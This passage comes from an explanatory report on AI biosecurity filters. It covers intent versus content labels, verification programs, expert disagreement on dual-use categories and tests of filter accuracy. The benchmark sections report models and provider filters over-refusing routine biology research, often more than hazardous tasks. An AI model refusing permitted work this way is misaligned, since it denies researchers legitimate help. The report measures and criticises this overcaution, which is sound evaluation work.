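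In the first test, a probe could do well largely by recognizing dangerous-sounding biology. That doesn't work on Bio-Conv, where the harmless conversations are also about biology. The two tests also differ in their harmful examples, so the subject of the harmless ones may not explain the whole gap. Still, Bio-Conv is closer to the problem of telling a scientist from an attacker, and the probe did worse on it. He et al. say performance still drops in professional conversations full of technical terms, because long expert discussions can look like malicious planning.

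Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a filter that checks every message. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, the filter would flag about 10,000 harmless messages. This is less of a problem if the probe only selects conversations for a slower system to examine.

The team also fine-tuned a language model as a classifier for comparison, and its published instructions show how much "harmful intent" can include. The biology version should return "yes" if any of these is true:

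- The conversation links biological agents or systems to deliberate harm.
- It provides "actionable guidance" on matters such as acquiring or delivering a biological weapon.
- It has a hypothetical, academic or comparative framing but "still enables real-world biological harm".

Only the first of these is about purpose, and the last tells the classifier to look past the purpose the framing suggests. The classifier should return "no" when the biology is clearly for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, education or defense, and there is "no attack guidance". The chemistry version has the same structure and takes its permitted purposes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

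Under these instructions, a vaccine researcher who received prohibited guidance would count as a case of harmful intent, while a would-be attacker who asked a textbook question in neutral words would not. This rule may be sensible for a filter, but it is largely based on content, so good results with it are weak evidence that a classifier can detect what users intend.

### Purpose rarely shows in the text

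The main objection to intent-based labels is that the text of a request usually contains little reliable evidence of purpose. Most people don't explain why they are asking, and those who do could be lying. A student, a vaccine developer and an attacker may all type the same sentence.

Probability theory gives a more exact version of this. Each piece of evidence changes the odds that a user means harm as follows:

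odds after = odds before × (share of harmful users who show the evidence ÷ share of harmless users who show it)

If harmful and harmless users are equally likely to write "I work in a vaccine laboratory", the sentence doesn't help distinguish them. Anyone can type a reassuring sentence, so attackers who learn which sentences work can write them about as often as harmless users do.

Few harmless users have a reason to state a harmful plan, so OpenAI's rule that a model should refuse when a user states one, even if the information is normally allowed, makes sense. Purpose is useful as a label mainly when users reveal that they intend harm. A company can use it to refuse requests that a content-based rule would allow, but has much less basis for using it to allow requests that such a rule would refuse.

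According to Anthropic's support page, the company's safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". That is reasonable for a content-based filter, but a dangerous passage in a search result would be poor evidence for a label that meant "this user intends harm".

Governments have had similar trouble with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. In the 1990s, Cuba accused the United States of using an aircraft to spread a crop pest. Treaty members held formal consultations in 1997, but Perry Robinson reports that they could not reach "a definitive conclusion". *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) adds that some countries disputed whether the treaty covered insects. The paper argues that the treaty's purpose-based definition has aged well, since it already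 covers hostile uses of pathogens designed with AI, but calls hostile intent "practically impossible to prove".

The proposed solution is to judge an institution by how it behaves. An assessor would score a facility from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the scores. Missing safety plans or a refusal to allow audits would count against the facility. A poor average could justify an investigation without anyone having to accuse a country of making weapons.

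The framework no longer measures intent directly, which avoids having to prove it. A careless laboratory could score as badly as a hostile one, which Bijl and colleagues accept because both are dangerous. Averaging the indicators could also hide a serious warning sign. A facility with perfect scores on three indicators and the worst possible score on transparency would average 1.75, close to the second-best tier.

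### Verifying who is asking

A company that can't find evidence of a user's purpose in a message can check who the user is, where they work and what their institution does. These facts are harder to fake than a sentence in a chat, so they can be much stronger evidence of purpose.

Proof that a user belongs to a suitable institution can be a good reason to trust them, even though lacking it is only a weak reason for suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of harmless users who ask advanced biology questions can provide this proof, compared with 0.1% of harmful ones. Providing it then divides the odds that a user is harmful by 200. Failing to provide it raises those odds by only about 25%, because most harmless users can't provide it either.

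Anthropic uses verification to decide who gets which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetted organizations can use Mythos, and life scientists can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it continues to check on customers after admitting them. The announcement doesn't list the admission criteria.

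The program is new. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Anthropic was planning to give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards would stay, which makes sense because verifying that someone is a biologist does little to show how they would use hacking tools. By August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was setting up an access program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

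OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a program that covers its mainline models and is open only to organizations. Applicants must provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may use the program only for activities described in the approved application, such as vaccine development, public health work or supervised scientific education.

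Under the terms, the customer also commits to reporting channels for misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. The customer must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline that the 2026 US research policy sets for reporting possible DGOF work. Many of these conditions, like the four indicators that Bijl and colleagues propose, concern how well an institution is run, which a company can check more easily than anyone's motives.

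OpenAI directs organizations that need its most capable biology models to a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company first offered it to selected enterprise customers that were working to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related initiative in which the company sponsors access for trusted developers of defenses against biological threats.

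All these programs verify an organization and its general purpose, not the purpose of each message. An approved vaccine maker may have thousands of conversations, and an employee with bad intentions would have the same credentials as their colleagues. This is probably why both companies keep monitoring or internal controls in place after approval.

Verification also doesn't remove the need for content-based labels. A company still has to decide which answers are sensitive enough to reserve for verified users, as BioTIER's experts did for its middle tier.

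### Customer screening for synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA already check both what is ordered and who is ordering it. Biologists order custom sequences for everyday research, but someone could also order part of a dangerous pathogen. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new national screening policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements.

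Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the standards for screening and verification and will test the suppliers. The policy also requires benchtop DNA printers to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized.

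Screening both the sequence and the customer is a useful precedent because neither check has to be sufficient alone. The sequence shows what the customer would receive, and the customer's identity helps the supplier judge whether the customer has a good reason to want it. AI companies can divide their checks in the same way.

The comparison is limited because a screener can check a DNA order against a list of worrying sequences, but there is no equally exact reference for checking an answer in ordinary language. A DNA company also ships a physical product to a known customer, whereas a chatbot may answer millions of people within seconds. Few of them would accept a background check before asking a routine question, such as one about flu vaccines. AI companies can realistically require verification for only a small share of biology questions, so they still need a good way to identify those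 questions.

The DNA policy also makes a government agency responsible for the standard, while OpenAI sets its own terms and may suspend access at its "sole discretion". But the policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding, which is a large gap. NTI wants Congress to extend it to every supplier, and points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

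### Who verification leaves out

Verification works best for people at large, well-organized institutions. OpenAI's biology program accepts only organizations, so an independent researcher can't apply alone. A second program, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A small start-up might have a good purpose but nobody to put in charge of insider threats.

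Students can benefit if their institution has access, because OpenAI's approved uses include supervised education. Someone studying alone would have to rely on the public version of the model, as would a journalist checking a claim about a laboratory leak or a retired virologist advising a local health department. These people have less documentation than a verified employee, but none of them is obviously more dangerous.

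AI companies that judge applicants by their governance and security could disproportionately exclude laboratories in poorer countries, including some that work on the outbreaks where the models would be most useful. Bijl and colleagues warn that differing biosafety standards and limited resources would complicate their own system for scoring facilities, and recommend helping countries to meet international standards.

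A program that is still small can also exclude professional biologists. In August, Anthropic said its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, which limited most biologists to its less capable Opus models. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the special access program that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

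How much exclusion harms unverified users depends on what they can still get. When Fable's safeguards block a biology question, the system may pass it to a less capable model, so the user often gets some answer. In an August update, Anthropic also narrowed the content that the safeguards treat as sensitive, which helped users without requiring them to prove anything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests, and says users should notice the difference most on everyday health and educational questions.

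## Whether expert reviewers agree on the categories

A classifier learns a definition from examples that people have labeled, whether the definition depends on content or on purpose. If two experts label the same text differently, the classifier either trains on contradictory labels or learns one expert's view and looks wrong to the other. Expert labels therefore deserve little trust if the experts can't agree.

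Little research has examined whether expert reviewers agree on the categories. US institutions have reviewed projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC) for about a decade, but no published study appears to have had several real committees judge the same projects. No one seems to have published a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, for human reviewers applying any of the US categories. The best evidence is an experiment with individual reviewers, supplemented by a survey, a workshop and the records of a few public disputes.

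### Eighteen experts and four projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave the same four projects to 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. The projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms:

- **Insect vectors:** using insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria.
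- **Unusual amino acids:** building proteins from components that cells don't normally use.
- **Immune escape:** helping a fungus that kills cockroaches evade the insects' immune defenses.
- **Psilocybin:** making bacteria produce a psychedelic drug for medical research.

Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. Each expert read a packet of four to eight pages on the project, then answered questions adapted from the government's guide to the 2014 policy, including its definition of DURC. They then rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 to 5 and chose which precautions the team should take from a list of eight, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

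On two of the four projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied about as much as the students' did. With the official definition in front of them, the experts also estimated what share of current synthetic biology research could be DURC. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged 46%. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of such research has little or no DURC potential.

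The experts also disagreed about precautions. The table shows how often two randomly chosen experts gave the same answer about whether a team should seriously consider or adopt a precaution.

| Precautions compared | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| All eight, all projects | 60% |
| Modifying or stopping the project | 81% |
| The other six | 53% |
| All eight, insect vectors only | 50% |
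| All eight, psilocybin only | 70% |

These figures include agreement by chance, but the published averages allow a rough correction. On average, experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%, so two answers drawn at random would differ about 42% of the time. The experts differed 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.42, or 0.05, so they agreed barely more than they would by chance. Chance agreement also inflates the 81%, because most experts rejected both of those precautions.

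This estimate pools different projects and precautions, so calculating it from the raw data might give a different number. It also measures agreement about what to do, since the reviewers rated risk on a scale and never judged whether a project was DURC. Still, only a large error would bring the figure near 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

Even when the experts agreed, they weren't necessarily right. They gave the immune escape project an average risk of only 1.60, and none wanted to stop it. But the competition's organizers consider that project a near miss, and in 2019 they added policies on gain-of-function work. The reviewers' packets didn't include the organizers' assessment.

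Real committees would probably disagree less than the study's reviewers did. The reviewers worked alone and could not question the scientists, and several said they lacked information. The four projects were also borderline by design. The team chose projects that had raised concern, and iGEM's rules had already excluded the most dangerous work. Neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a review of any of them, because none involved a listed agent or outcome.

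These limits matter less for classifiers. Like the reviewers in this study, people who label training examples often work alone from a short text and can't ask the writer questions. A filter also has to classify every borderline message, so reviewers' disagreement about borderline cases is a good guide to where its labels will be unreliable.

### What a committee adds

Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a five-person review committee, the minimum size under US policy, would include nobody with that view. If a quarter of all experts hold it, and the institution picks members at random, the probability is

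(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%.

The figure is 51% for the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop. Two institutions could therefore discuss the same project quite differently simply because of who was on the committee. Greene and colleagues add that discussion tends to make group members surer of their view when they already agree at the start.

Majority voting would hide much of this variation. By the same arithmetic, a majority of the committee would want to stop the insect project only about 10% of the time, and the psilocybin project less than 2% of the time. Most committees would reach the same decision even though their members disagreed. An AI company could get more consistent labels by having five experts label each example and taking the majority answer, but it would need to keep the individual votes to know which labels were contested.

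Institutions also differ in what they choose to review. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed biosafety professionals in spring 2024. About 52% of academic respondents said their workplace also reviewed experiments that the DURC policy did not cover, compared with 28% of those at commercial organizations. When asked whether their workplace did research subject to the policy, about one in eight of those who answered did not know. The survey suggests that some experiments would be reviewed at one institution but not at another, though it can't show whether two institutions would classify the same experiment differently.

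### Reading the 2024 policy

Several people who expected to apply the 2024 policy feared that two institutions would follow the same rules in opposite ways. They were among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who discussed the policy at a two-day workshop in October 2024, which Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. Most participants supported the policy's aims. Their complaints were about its wording and the lack of guidance.

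Some of the problems they raised came from real gaps. For example, they disagreed about what counts as a pandemic. Some thought the word should cover HIV or even the common cold, while others expected officials to exclude diseases that are already widespread. One participant would not have thought of mpox as a potential pandemic pathogen before its recent outbreaks.

Other complaints suggest that people had misread the policy. One participant asked how anyone could define "directly", a word that the 2024 definition of DURC no longer used. Another worried that the item on changing a pathogen's host range would cover routine work with "every one of the *E. coli* on campus", though the policy's list of agents would have excluded most of those bacteria. If biosafety professionals can misread a policy, a company should expect its labelers to make similar mistakes, even with a well-written definition.

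The worry about *E. coli* has become more reasonable since then. The 2026 definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research applies to any biological agent, so changing the host range of a harmless bacterium now counts as one of the seven listed outcomes. Such a project stays out of the category only because it doesn't meet the test of serious consequences.

The participants also saw why officials might avoid strict definitions. One pointed out that a list of agents gives people guidance but also encourages them to treat everything not on it as acceptable. Many wanted case studies of real research that had caused concern, with an explanation of why. The guidance for the 2024 policy included example scenarios, but the 2026 policy has no worked examples.

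The workshop can't measure disagreement, because the participants didn't label a shared set of cases. The organizers also invited the participants and chose quotations to illustrate the most common themes. The workshop is better evidence of which words reviewers have trouble with than of how often they would reach different decisions.

### The bird flu papers

The best-documented split among expert reviewers concerns two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with known infections had died. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted the papers in 2011. Both papers described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu.

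The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had proposed the DURC definition, whether the journals should publish the details. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board could make recommendations but had no legal authority over publication. The case is unusually relevant to AI filters because the experiments were already finished, and the board had to decide how much of a text the public should see.

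| Date | Reviewers | Kawaoka paper | Fouchier paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | NSABB | Unanimous: publish without key details | Unanimous: publish without key details |
| February 2012 | 22 participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting | Preference for full disclosure, after safety and communication work | Same |
| March 2012 | NSABB, revised papers | Unanimous: publish in full | 12 to 6: publish after revisions |

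The first two rows come from official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and the last comes from NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). In the final vote on the Fouchier paper, two board members picked at random would have been on the same side about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, but this was a single, very difficult case.

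The board's members disagreed about whether the public should see a DURC paper, but they don't seem to have disagreed about the category itself. In 2011, the board found that both papers met the criteria for DURC, and in March 2012 it concluded that the revised versions still raised dual-use concerns. An AI company's experts could likewise agree on every tag and still argue about which tagged answers to block.

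The majority and the minority disagreed about what the Fouchier paper would make possible. The 12 members who favored publication thought its data were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The other six thought the virus seemed to have both properties, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

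They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the information to improve flu monitoring in animals and people and to inform vaccine decisions. The minority doubted that existing monitoring could make much use of it soon, and warned that attention to these mutations might distract from more important ones in nature. Both groups considered international cooperation essential, but the majority were more concerned that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information.

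The board's change of position between the two rounds is weaker evidence of inconsistency. In March it received revised papers, new data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. It had also learned that the government still had no secure way to share any redacted details with scientists who needed them. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns says officials "couldn't make redaction work". The WHO group had reached the same conclusion in February. Some members may therefore have changed their vote without changing their view of the danger, because redaction, their preferred option, was no longer available.

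Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing the Fouchier paper, blamed the choice of evidence. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his letter to NIH, in which he called the meeting's picture of the risks and benefits "one-sided". He said that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work were themselves involved in similar research, and that the board had heard from nobody doing frontline control of the virus. (Osterholm directed the research center that publishes CIDRAP News.)

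*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports the reply from NIH's Amy Patterson. She said that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda, that officials concerned with controlling the virus had attended, and that Osterholm himself had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments. The letters don't settle who was right, but they show that choosing which experts to consult can be as contentious as the vote.

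Later in 2012, the board tried to describe which bird flu research might call for restricted publication. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes:

1. The research creates strains that could substantially harm populations of people or animals, for example because they spread more easily.
2. The harm could happen in the near term.
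3. Countermeasures are missing, limited or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would take little further information and only readily accessible skills, technology and materials.

The list divides one judgment into four, so reviewers can say which part they disagree about. But the board acknowledged that applying terms such as "substantial harm" and "near-term" still took judgment. It also left open whether a paper had to have all four attributes. The report concludes from the 12 to 6 vote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

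### Later disputes over coverage

Ten years later, scientists and officials argued about whether a coronavirus experiment belonged under federal review. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper on a hybrid virus that combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of an early strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the early strain killed 100% and Omicron caused only mild illness.

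The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain. Critics pointed out that it was much deadlier than Omicron. The 2017 guidance defined an enhanced pathogen by an increase in transmissibility or virulence but did not specify which parent to compare a hybrid with, so both sides could accept the same results and still disagree about the label.

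They also disagreed about who should have made the decision. An official at NIH's infectious disease institute said the researchers should have told the institute about the experiments beforehand. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. It said it did not have to report the experiments to the institute because it had paid for them itself.

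In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the health department's framework for reviewing experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen. The framework gave funding agencies no standard for interpreting that phrase, and the auditors warned that agencies might apply it inconsistently and fail to refer some projects for review. Under the 2024 policy, the phrase means that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". That was an improvement, although reviewers could still disagree about which likelihoods are trivial.

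The 2025 pause on about 40 NIH-funded projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, led to another dispute, mainly between the agency and scientists in the field. The 2024 policy, which exempted the tuberculosis bacterium, was closer to the scientists' view. There seems to be no public record of how NIH's reviewers judged each project, so we can't tell from the dispute how far the reviewers agreed with one another.

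The two sides could agree that an experiment would make the bacterium resistant to a useful drug, which is one of the listed outcomes, and still disagree about whether the consequences for society would be significant.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The government's main argument for the 2026 policy is that some research is too dangerous to fund, whatever its scientific value. In a joint statement, HHS, the US health department, said that scientific progress "must never come at the expense of public safety or national security". It promised to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The policy, as quoted by CIDRAP, refers to "clear cases" in which the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks.

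Many critics doubt that the definition separates such cases from ordinary research, though few would deny that the cases exist. Even Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks that officials could apply the definition too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a reporter that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

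The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to prohibition as well as to the broad categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, though he saw the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. Even a perfectly clear definition would not settle the ASM's objection, which is partly about what should happen to research inside the category.

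Practitioners outside the laboratory were also divided. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), the hospital infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi warns against "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies". Another specialist, Brenna Doran, asks what gap an additional oversight committee would fill. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, is more positive and says the policy emphasizes careful oversight and transparency.

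In criticizing the policy, Salehi seems to assume that it bans more than it does. The government prohibits funding for DGOF research. Potential DGOF research can go ahead after review, and much gain-of-function work is in neither category. But the policy's terms are vague enough that a cautious institution might avoid research the government would have allowed.

Trust in the government affects these reactions too. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, Lipsitch said he would be "95% supportive" of the 2025 executive order that led to the policy if the Bush or Biden administration had written it. But he worried about how the Trump administration would implement it. Someone who expects officials to misuse a vague term has a good reason to oppose it, even if a more trusted agency could apply it sensibly.

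### Four kinds of disagreement

Most of these disputes involve one or more of four kinds of disagreement. They respond differently to a clearer definition.

| Kind | What reviewers disagree about | Example | Could a clearer definition remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | What will happen | Whether the Fouchier paper would soon help someone cause harm | Mostly no |
| **Threshold** | How much risk is enough | What counts as a "substantial" risk | Partly |
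| **Benefits** | Whether the gains justify the risk | How much the bird flu data would help to monitor the virus | No, but it can keep this judgment out of the label |
| **Scope** | What the rule covers | Which parent strain to compare a hybrid virus with | Mostly yes |

Disagreements about **likelihood** concern facts that nobody knows yet. Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the same background information, such as how often similar projects succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse the results. They suspect that experts rated the four projects as less risky than students did partly because experts have more often seen promising ideas fail. Shared information should help, but the board members who split 12 to 6 had read the same papers and heard the same presentations.

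A government can reduce disagreement about the threshold by defining it with a number or ranked examples. One workshop participant wanted policies to borrow the fixed confidence levels that intelligence analysts use. Greene and colleagues point to US nuclear regulators, who set a very low risk limit that almost everyone would accept and then require whatever precautions keep the risk below it. Greene and colleagues concede that the risk of someone misusing research is much harder to model than the risk of a reactor accident.

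A numerical threshold also works only if reviewers can estimate the risk. Suppose a rule covered any experiment with at least a 5% chance of a dangerous outcome. If one reviewer put the chance at 1% and another at 10%, they would label the experiment differently even though both understood the rule.

Reviewers can sometimes judge risk separately from benefits. In the study by Greene and colleagues, people who expected greater benefits from a project did not rate its risk significantly higher or lower, although the small sample could have hidden a modest effect. A label that described only risk would therefore avoid one source of disagreement. The 2024 policy came close to this, whereas the 2026 definition includes the benefits of medical countermeasures in the classification. Judging benefits at a later step would make the labels more consistent, but reviewers would still disagree about benefits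 when they decided what to allow.

Disagreements about scope are the easiest to fix. Students rated the psilocybin project's risk at 3.50 on average, and experts rated it at 1.80. Greene and colleagues think the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. One sentence in the instructions could have settled that. The instructions could also have specified how to treat hybrid viruses, and whether a change in host range matters only if it affects people.

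A rule with a clear scope can still omit things it should cover. The 2014 policy's list of 15 agents left little room for argument about what it covered, but it didn't include the SARS coronavirus. If an AI company labeled messages with that list, its reviewers might agree almost perfectly and still miss questions about a dangerous virus.

The DGOF definition combines all four kinds of judgment in a single yes-or-no answer, so a split vote doesn't show what the reviewers disagree about. Greene and colleagues recommend review forms on which each person gives scores and also explains what could be harmed and how. They also advise committee members to think privately, then share all their initial thoughts before the discussion starts, which makes it harder for confident or senior colleagues to dominate. A company could ask the same of the experts who label its training data, then correct the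 instructions if the experts disagreed about scope, or look for better evidence if they disagreed about likelihood. BioTIER's consensus rule leaves out the prompts that experts disagreed on, which are the ones a company could learn this from.

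## What biology filters block and miss in tests

AI companies already run biology filters, although experts disagree about what these filters should catch. Tests in 2026 found that the filters blocked many requests for ordinary research and medical help and let through many tasks with a hidden danger. The error rates varied greatly with the test questions and with what the testers counted as an error.

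### Routine research and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with two sets of tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files and run software. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, and many contain alarming words. In one, the agent designs molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which is normal work in antivenom development. The 46 hazardous tasks are fictional requests that read like ordinary laboratory work, and an agent has to analyze the attached data to notice the danger.

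The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use files and tools. They ran each configuration three times on every task.

The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Those spreads of 67 and 61 points compare with the spread of over 90 points that Marshall and colleagues found with BioTIER. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both sets. Almost every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A filter that refused at random would refuse both equally often, so most of these systems were worse than chance at distinguishing the two.

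Most refusals came from provider-side filters, which blocked the request before the model could reason about it. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues don't report an overall share for the 16 configurations, but in most of them filters blocked more tasks than the models declined.

### Why the filters seem to react to wording

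Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react mainly to the words in a request. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", whereas the experts had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. A filter that responded to such terms would block more of the routine tasks than the hazardous ones, and almost all of the filters did. The gap also widened as the tasks moved from biosafety level 1 to level 3, which laboratories use for more dangerous organisms. This fits the same explanation, since requests about dangerous organisms usually include their names.

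The team also reports that systems that refused more routine work tended to refuse more hazardous work, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 configurations (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The team takes this as a sign that the same surface features trigger both kinds of refusal.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the difference between the two sets. If one company blocks most of biology and another blocks very little, the block rates on the two sets will correlate across companies whatever the filters respond to. The configurations are also far from independent, because half of them use Anthropic models and several pair the same model with two harnesses. A more direct test would be to change only the wording of a task, or only the attached data, and see which change affects the result.

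The experts designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the results don't measure how filters perform on ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests may well contain dangerous words. They also don't measure how much harm a missed task could do, because the team counted any attempt at an answer as acceptance, even a useless one. About 10% of the 5,136 runs left no usable record, and the team counted those as not blocked, which may have lowered the refusal rates a little. Only two example tasks are public, so outsiders can't check most of the labels.

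Wintermute and colleagues treat refusals of the routine tasks as a measure of strictness. They don't claim that every task is perfectly safe, and they accept that developers may reasonably choose different levels of strictness. But the tasks come from published work, so a system that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published it.

The team also asked the agents to judge each task instead of doing it. An agent had to accept or refuse the task and choose reasons from a fixed list based partly on the Fink report's categories. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks in this format, compared with 13% when they were given the request directly. The gain is small and uncertain because the filters still blocked many requests before the agents could judge them.

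When GPT-5.5 acted as a judge in one harness, it also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. It had declined about 4% when the team asked it to do the work. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to reject routine tasks.

The scoring in this part of the study would also penalize a company that uses policy categories as tags. An agent got credit for a routine task only if it accepted the task and raised no flags. The study would have marked an agent wrong for accepting the antivenom task but tagging it as toxin research, although a system that separates tagging from blocking should do that.

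### Screening the request, the answer or both

If filters respond too much to the words in a request, a company could screen the answer instead. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested this by adding extra filters to several companies' models and recording which part of the system intervened, whether with a refusal, a redaction or just a warning.

The simplest filters checked the text for surface features. One that checked only the answer intervened on 97.7% of legitimate biology questions, and one that checked both the request and the answer intervened on 72.0%. In a separate set of matched prompts, the second filter intervened more often on the benign prompts than on the dual-use ones.

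The request had little influence on the combined filter's individual decisions. Removing any single feature of the request changed fewer than 1% of those decisions, while removing one feature of the answer's layout changed 37.3%. A helpful answer to a harmless question can have the same layout as a dangerous one, so a filter that relies on layout will make many mistakes.

These results are weak evidence against labels based on what an answer contains, because the filters barely examined the content. Mahato presents the filters as diagnostic cases, not real defenses. In the same study, a language model acting as a moderator did far better. It intervened on 3.3% of held-out legitimate questions when added to Gemini 3.5 and 0% when added to OpenAI's o4-mini, and still intervened much more often on dual-use prompts than on benign ones. In a later run with other models, the moderator often returned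 its verdict in the wrong format. Mahato counted those verdicts as interventions, so the moderator exceeded the limit on blocking legitimate work.

An added filter also can't undo a refusal that has already happened. For each request, let *P* be 1 if the model or its provider refuses and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be 1 if the added filter intervenes on a request that reaches it. The final result is then

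*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

so *I* can never be lower than *P*. On the legitimate questions, these earlier refusals came to 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. A university that added its own filter to Opus 4.8 would still see about a third of such questions refused, however good its filter was. The exact shares are tentative, because the creator of that question set had not yet had people check how far they agreed on its labels.

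Testers can easily credit the wrong filter. In a second study, Mahato gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 47 matched groups of prompts from RefusalBench, the test that varies the biological risk while keeping the framing constant. Even without an added filter, Opus or its provider refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the benign ones. Of two added filters, one changed nothing and the other only stopped two more benign prompts. Both filters looked successful when the whole system was measured, because with either one it intervened on all 47 dual-use prompts and fewer than half of the benign ones.

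Opus 4.5 separated the RefusalBench prompts much better than the later Opus models separated the BioSecBench-Refusal tasks. This is probably because RefusalBench puts the risk in the prompt text, where a filter can detect it, although the models and methods also differed.

The choice of harmless examples mattered at least as much. The system that refused 21 of the 47 benign RefusalBench prompts (45%) did not intervene on any of the held-out tasks from LAB-Bench, a test of ordinary biology research skills. A company could truthfully report either 45% or 0% as its rate of mistaken blocks. On another set of 104 matched pairs, the system intervened on 30% of the benign prompts and 91% of those the set's creator marked for refusal. It distinguished usefully between the two groups, but its rate on benign prompts exceeded the 20% limit Mahato had set in advance.

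None of these figures measures whether dangerous information remained in an answer after a filter had edited it. Mahato tested whether language models could judge that by adding or deleting material in answers and checking whether the models recognized the direction of the change. When the models had to score every criterion in response to a single prompt, they were right 36% to 59% of the time, far below the 90% that Mahato required.

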